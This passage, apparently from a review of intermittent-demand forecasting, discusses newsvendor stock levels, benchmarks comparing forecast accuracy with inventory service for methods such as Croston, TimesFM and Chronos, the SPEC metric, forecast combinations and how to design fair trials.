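The windows from the training files were harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from having the records in the training data was at most 5.2% of the loss, or 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The adjustment assumes that the two groups did not differ in other ways that affect the loss.

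A second experiment helps explain why the effect was small. The researchers added copies of chosen windows to the training data and continued training six models. The copies became detectably easier to forecast after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, though one model showed no effect after 320. The researchers estimate that the original Chronos training used each day of the rainfall records only about once.

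These results suggest that Chronos is unlikely to gain much from a single exposure to this kind of data, but they are weaker evidence about models that train on the same series many times. A limit of about 5% on the gain is also too loose to rule out contamination as the cause of a small lead. For comparison, the M5 winner beat exponential smoothing by only 3.4% on individual items, though that figure uses a different measure.

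## Choosing a method when errors have different costs

A planner who can price each kind of error can choose the forecast with the lowest expected cost, even if another forecast scores better on a general accuracy measure. Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs £9 and each unit left over costs £1. Stocking one more unit saves £9 if demand exceeds the current stock and costs £1 if it does not, so adding units is worthwhile until the chance of covering all demand reaches 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The best stock level is therefore the 90% quantile of demand.

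This is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write c_u for the cost of a unit short and c_o for the cost of a unit too many. In that notation:

best stock = quantile of demand at level c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The table applies the £9 and £1 costs to the worked example from the section on accuracy measures, an item with a 30% chance of demand in each period and an average order of five units.

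| Stock for one period | Chance of meeting all demand | Expected units short | Expected units left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 70% | 1.50 | 0 | £13.50 |
| 2 (mean of 1.5, rounded up) | 73% | 0.91 | 1.41 | £9.55 |
| 6 (90% quantile) | 94% | 0.12 | 4.62 | **£5.73** |

Stocking six units leaves more than four unused in an average period, but it costs 40% less than stocking the mean. The best stock level depends heavily on the cost ratio. If a shortage cost only twice as much as a spare unit, it would be the 67% quantile, which is zero.

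With the £9 and £1 costs, the expected cost is proportional to the quantile loss at the 90% level, so both give the same ranking of methods. MAE and RMSE may give a different ranking.

Stock usually has to last longer than one period. If deliveries take six months and the planner reviews stock monthly, each order must cover seven months, so the planner needs a distribution for total demand over those seven months. In this example, the 90% quantile of that total is 20 units. Adding up seven monthly 90% quantiles of 6 units would give 42, which is too high because demand is very unlikely to reach 6 units in every month.

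In *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated failures of truck parts in 48 scenarios and passed each method's forecasts to the same stock policy. XGBoost had a lower MAE than Croston's method (0.43 against 0.52), but its inventory cost was 11% higher. A random forest had the same MAE as XGBoost, but its cost was only 1% above Croston's. MAE was therefore a poor guide to inventory cost. The 1% gap is too small to show that Croston's method is cheaper than a random forest.

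In simulations on M5 data, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025, *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*) found that forecast accuracy matters more when holding stock costs about as much as losing sales, or more. When losing sales costs more than holding stock, the most accurate method may not be the best for inventory, especially for intermittent products.

### The benchmark of 38 methods

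In September 2026, *Accuracy Is Not Service* compared 38 methods using real orders from a company that supplies spare parts under contract. The data covered 3,828 parts and 20,330 orders, many for several parts. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. If three parts are each available 90% of the time, independently, an order for all three can be filled only 73% of the time.

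All methods used the same rule for the stock level S, with a six-month delivery time and a monthly review:

S = 7μ + zσ√7

Here μ is the method's monthly forecast, σ is its estimate of the standard deviation of monthly demand, and z is a safety factor (0.84 for an 80% service target and 1.28 for 90%). With the true mean and standard deviation of the worked example, the rule gives 19 units at the 90% target, close to the correct 20. If a method forecasts the median, which is zero, instead of the mean, the rule gives fewer than nine units, enough to cover seven months' demand only 42% of the time.

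The table shows results at the 80% target. The inventory column is relative to the naive method.

| Method | Accuracy rank | MASE | Orders filled completely | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 3 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai | 34 | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
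| Croston | 35 | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Across all 38 methods, the more accurate ones tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between accuracy rank and service rank was −0.555 (95% interval −0.78 to −0.26).

Bias explains much of this. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston over-forecast annual demand by 8.9 units per part, and TimesFM under-forecast it by 8.3. Average demand in the wider panel was about 18 units a year, so both errors are large. Croston's known mathematical bias is at most about 11% with a smoothing constant of 0.2, so most of its excess must have another source, probably parts whose demand had fallen or stopped. The stock rule turns this excess into extra safety stock.

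### Better forecasts or more stock

TimesFM and Croston's method differ in both service and inventory, so comparing them does not show which one forecasts better. Other pairs in the table are more informative. Croston's method and Moirai, a pretrained model, had almost the same MASE and similar inventories, but Croston's method filled 86% of orders and Moirai 72%. Chronos-Bolt-small held 44% less stock than the weighted moving average and filled as many orders. Some of these differences may arise because each method estimated σ in its own way.

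Adding stock indiscriminately helped much less. In a separate test on 500 parts, doubling TimesFM's forecasts tripled the value of the inventory but raised the average share of demand months served in full only from 64% to 72%. The gain may have been so small because doubling a forecast of zero still gives zero.

The unusual definition of MASE also contributes to the negative correlation. *Accuracy Is Not Service* divides the error in each part's six-month total by the error of a benchmark forecast for the same six months, based on the last three training months. The usual divisor is the naive forecast's error on the training data. If the benchmark's error is zero, the study uses the raw error in units. For a part with no demand in those nine months, a forecast of half a unit a month therefore enters the method's average as 3.0, while a forecast of zero enters as 0. A part with demand in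 10% of months has a 39% chance of nine consecutive months without demand.

Over-forecasting therefore worsens the accuracy score but improves the service score. Rankings barely changed when the researchers tried other naive scales, but those scores still used absolute error, which favours forecasts of the median. Since the stock rule needs the mean, ranking by squared error would have been a fairer test of whether accuracy and service conflict.

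A shared safety factor also puts methods with low forecasts at a disadvantage, because a planner could give them a larger one. When the researchers gave each method the factor that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant (p = 0.09). With the factor that maximised each method's service, the correlation was −0.38 (p = 0.02). Even the largest factor tested did not make up for low forecasts, as TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled at most 63% of orders, compared with 97% to 98% for the methods that over-forecast.

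RAF and M5 have no records of multi-part orders, so for these datasets the researchers measured service by the share of months with demand in which stock covered all of it. On this measure, the correlation was −0.58 for the industrial parts, −0.17 for RAF and +0.36 for M5. With 38 methods, a correlation of −0.17 could easily arise by chance. The M5 test used monthly sales of 250 products. Only about 5% of test months had no sales, so forecasts that were too high in those months had little effect.

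The accuracy ranking is uncertain because the study's tests could not distinguish between the leading methods across 31 demand patterns. The benchmark is good evidence that choosing a method by absolute error can leave a company that does not adjust its stock policy short of stock, but much weaker evidence that an inaccurate forecast is better in itself.

### Changing Chronos-2's normalisation

The researchers also tried to correct Chronos-2's low forecasts without retraining the model. Chronos-2 normally subtracts a series' mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. On sparse data, the zeros pull that mean far below the size of a typical order. The modified version uses the mean and standard deviation of the non-zero values instead.

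For the first ten months of the pump-seal series, the overall mean is 0.4 and the non-zero mean is 1.33. An output of zero on the normalised scale would therefore become a forecast of 1.33 seals a month instead of 0.4. The actual change is harder to predict because the inputs change too. A month without demand becomes −2.8 instead of −0.6, which is unlike most of the model's training inputs.

| Measure | Original | Modified |
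|---|---|---|
| MASE, pooled over parts | **0.831** | 0.948 |
| Bias over six months, in units | −2.52 | **−0.10** |
| Demand months served in full, 90% target | 77.5% | **92.0%** |
| Orders filled completely | 54% | **63%** |

Service and forecast error both rose because the change removed nearly all of the negative bias. On RAF, the share of demand months served in full rose from 61% to 78%. MASE is based on absolute error, which favours low forecasts on sparse series, so a higher MASE does not necessarily mean a worse estimate of the mean.

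The change raised the average forecast by about 37%, so some of the improvement, but probably not all of it, comes from more stock. A hurdle version of the model had an average forecast twice as high as the modified model's but served only 88% of demand months in full. A simpler control would be to multiply the original forecasts by 1.37. When the researchers scaled TimesFM's forecasts by a similar factor, 1.39, its service rose by only about four percentage points, though that test used a different target and fewer parts. Even after the change, Chronos-2 filled only as many complete orders as the naive method.

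### Scoring forecasts by stock-keeping cost

Another approach is to build the costs into the accuracy measure. Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, proposed stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs (SPEC), which treats each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary warehouse. In each period, every unit in stock and every unit of unmet demand adds a penalty equal to its age, meaning the number of periods since it arrived or since a customer asked for it, including the current one:

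SPEC = (1/n) Σₜ [0.75 × total age of unmet units + 0.25 × total age of units in stock]

The weights can change with the application. These make a shortage three times as costly as a spare unit of the same age.

In their example, demand for eight units arrives in period 9. One model forecasts all eight a period early, and another forecasts only four, also a period early. The forecast of four scores better on MAE, 0.86 to 1.14, because MAE counts the early delivery as two errors. The forecast of eight scores much better on SPEC, 0.14 to 2.00, because forecasting only four leaves customers waiting.

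SPEC has its own distortions. A unit that waits three periods adds 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the total age, so the penalty grows roughly with the square of the delay. A small constant bias also builds up over the test, whereas a planner would notice the growing stock and order less. Martin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between SPEC and estimated costs for car parts, against −0.02 for MAE. But they calculated those costs from assumed values for each forecasting error, so some of the agreement may come from how they calculated the costs.

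The best-known comparison using SPEC is now mainly of historical interest. In *Demand Forecasting Intermittent and Lumpy Time Series*, Kiefer, Grimm and colleagues (2021) tested nine models on 120 M5 series over four successive 28-day periods, using only past sales.

| Method | SPEC | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Croston | **4.75** | 2.15 |
| LSTM | 5.96 | **0.98** |
| Automatic ARIMA | 6.93 | 1.04 |
| Random forest | 8.19 | 1.14 |
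| LSTM with an extra layer | 8.57 | 1.04 |
| XGBoost | 12.01 | 1.13 |

The abstract describes Croston's method as "just ahead" of the LSTM, but the LSTM's SPEC is 26% higher. On MASE, the LSTM does better. Croston's MASE is surprisingly poor, since a forecast near the mean usually scores about 1 or less on sparse series. Its forecasts may have been far too high, an error that SPEC penalises less than a shortage. The LSTM's result is also sensitive to its architecture, as adding a layer raised its SPEC by 44%. The study shows that the choice of error measure can change which method ranks first, but it provides little evidence about current neural networks or models that use price data.

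### Choosing a method for each series

No method suits every item, so a planner might choose a method for each item separately. A single sparse series contains too little evidence to guide that choice, but a classifier can learn from thousands of series which method suits which features. Zhang (2025), in *Intelligent Routing for Sparse Demand Forecasting*, trained such classifiers, called routers, on 19,646 daily sales series from the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita and tested them on 5,000 others. The routers chose among seven methods: ETS, Croston's method, the naive forecast, a moving average, LightGBM, DeepAR and PatchTST.

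The best router, a neural network that takes the raw series as input, scored 2.051 over 14 days on a logarithmic error measure, 12% lower than the 2.323 for PatchTST, the best single method reported. The router picked the best method for only 43% of series, but missing the best one adds little error when several methods are nearly as good. A simple rule based on variability and weekly correlation scored 2.209.

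The benchmark was weak, however. Zhang did not report results for the moving average or the naive forecast used alone, even though the rule sends the most irregular series to the moving average. Zhang also trained the neural networks for only 100 iterations because computing power was limited, so some of the router's lead may come from avoiding undertrained networks.

The best forecast also depends on the error measure. In the worked example, it is 0.68 units under squared logarithmic error, less than half the mean and far below the 90% quantile of six. A router trained on this measure would be a poor guide to stock levels unless the planner retrained it on the relevant quantile loss.

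### Combining methods

Averaging forecasts from several methods avoids having to choose one, and can reduce error when the methods' errors differ. The weights can be equal or depend on the series. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, used XGBoost to weight 12 methods by features such as ADI, CV² and the run of zeros at the end of a series, or by how much the methods' forecasts differed.

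On M5, the best combination tested had an RMSSE 3% below that of the best single method, IMAPA. A simple average did not beat IMAPA. On RAF, the gains were 22% at three months, 14% at six and 7% at twelve. These gains may partly reflect lower forecasts, which have an advantage under RMSSE in short tests. Dropping weak methods such as the naive forecast, which is zero for most RAF parts, made the combination worse. The results for the combination of IMAPA and CatBoost described earlier may also partly reflect lower forecasts.

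Gains at high quantiles are more relevant to setting stock levels. Li and colleagues reduced the loss at the 97.5% quantile by 14% on M5 but only 2% on RAF, compared with the best single method.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured inventory costs directly in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*. They combined forecasts from a Poisson model, a negative binomial model and two methods that resample past demand. The table shows the average cost per series when a shortage costs 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a spare unit.

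| Forecast | M5, 4:1 | M5, 9:1 | M5, 19:1 | RAF, 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | **64.6** | 93.9 | 129.1 | 72.1 |
| Negative binomial | 67.1 | 97.5 | 132.4 | **70.9** |
| Equal weights | 65.6 | 93.9 | 124.5 | 73.1 |
| Weights with the lowest past cost | 65.2 | **92.3** | **121.6** | 72.4 |
| Weights with the lowest past CRPS | 65.5 | 93.9 | 124.9 | 73.8 |

Combining forecasts helped most on M5 when shortages were very expensive. On RAF at a 9:1 cost ratio, the negative binomial alone had the lowest cost, although the combination chosen by CRPS had a 15% lower CRPS.

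An all-zero benchmark would have helped here as well. At the 4:1 ratio, one method on RAF held almost no stock and ran 7.64 units short per part. Total demand was therefore probably just under eight units per part, so stocking nothing would have cost about 70 at the 9:1 ratio, and no method in the table clearly beats that. About 90% of RAF months have no demand, so the 90% quantile of a typical part lies at the boundary between zero and a whole order, which makes the 9:1 ratio a poor test of RAF forecasts.

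### Designing a fair trial

In a fair comparison, every method should forecast the quantity used in the decision, and the scoring measure should favor accurate forecasts of that quantity. Budgeting uses the mean, while stocking uses a quantile of total demand until the next delivery. If a pretrained model reports a median and Croston's method reports a mean, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the choice of output.

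The trial should include an all-zero forecast, the historical distribution and a recent moving average. These take almost no computing time and can change the conclusion. Ebrahim and colleagues found that TimesFM-3's apparent lead on intermittent demand disappeared once they added simple benchmarks. If a new model also receives prices, promotions or a longer history, the researchers should run it with and without them to separate the benefit of the model from that of the extra information. They should tune all methods comparably and fix the settings before the final test.

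Failed runs also need to be reported, because otherwise a model that often fails could get credit for the forecasts that replace its own. *Accuracy Is Not Service* recorded every failure instead of substituting a simple forecast, so six of its seven deep-learning methods have no rank on RAF.

Comparing methods requires several test periods. If a stock decision covers seven months, three test periods that don't overlap take 21 months of data. Even a large trial may be too small to tell which of two good methods is better.

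Results should be reported separately for each volume group, with groups based on earlier data or forecasts, because filtering by test outcomes can distort the results. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped 1,587 M5 series that had no sales in the 56 days used to set the weights but sold again in the test period, arguing that the return was unpredictable from past sales. But a shop still has to decide how much of those products to stock, and removing them hides the cost of using a method that forecasts zero too readily.

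For stock decisions, the trial should vary each method's safety factor and plot service against inventory. A method is better if it gives more service for the same stock, or the same service for less. If a moving average with a larger safety factor matches a new model's service with the same inventory, the planner has no reason to switch to the new model. The stock policy should also be tested separately, because *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023) found in M5 simulations that improving the policy could save more than improving the forecasts.
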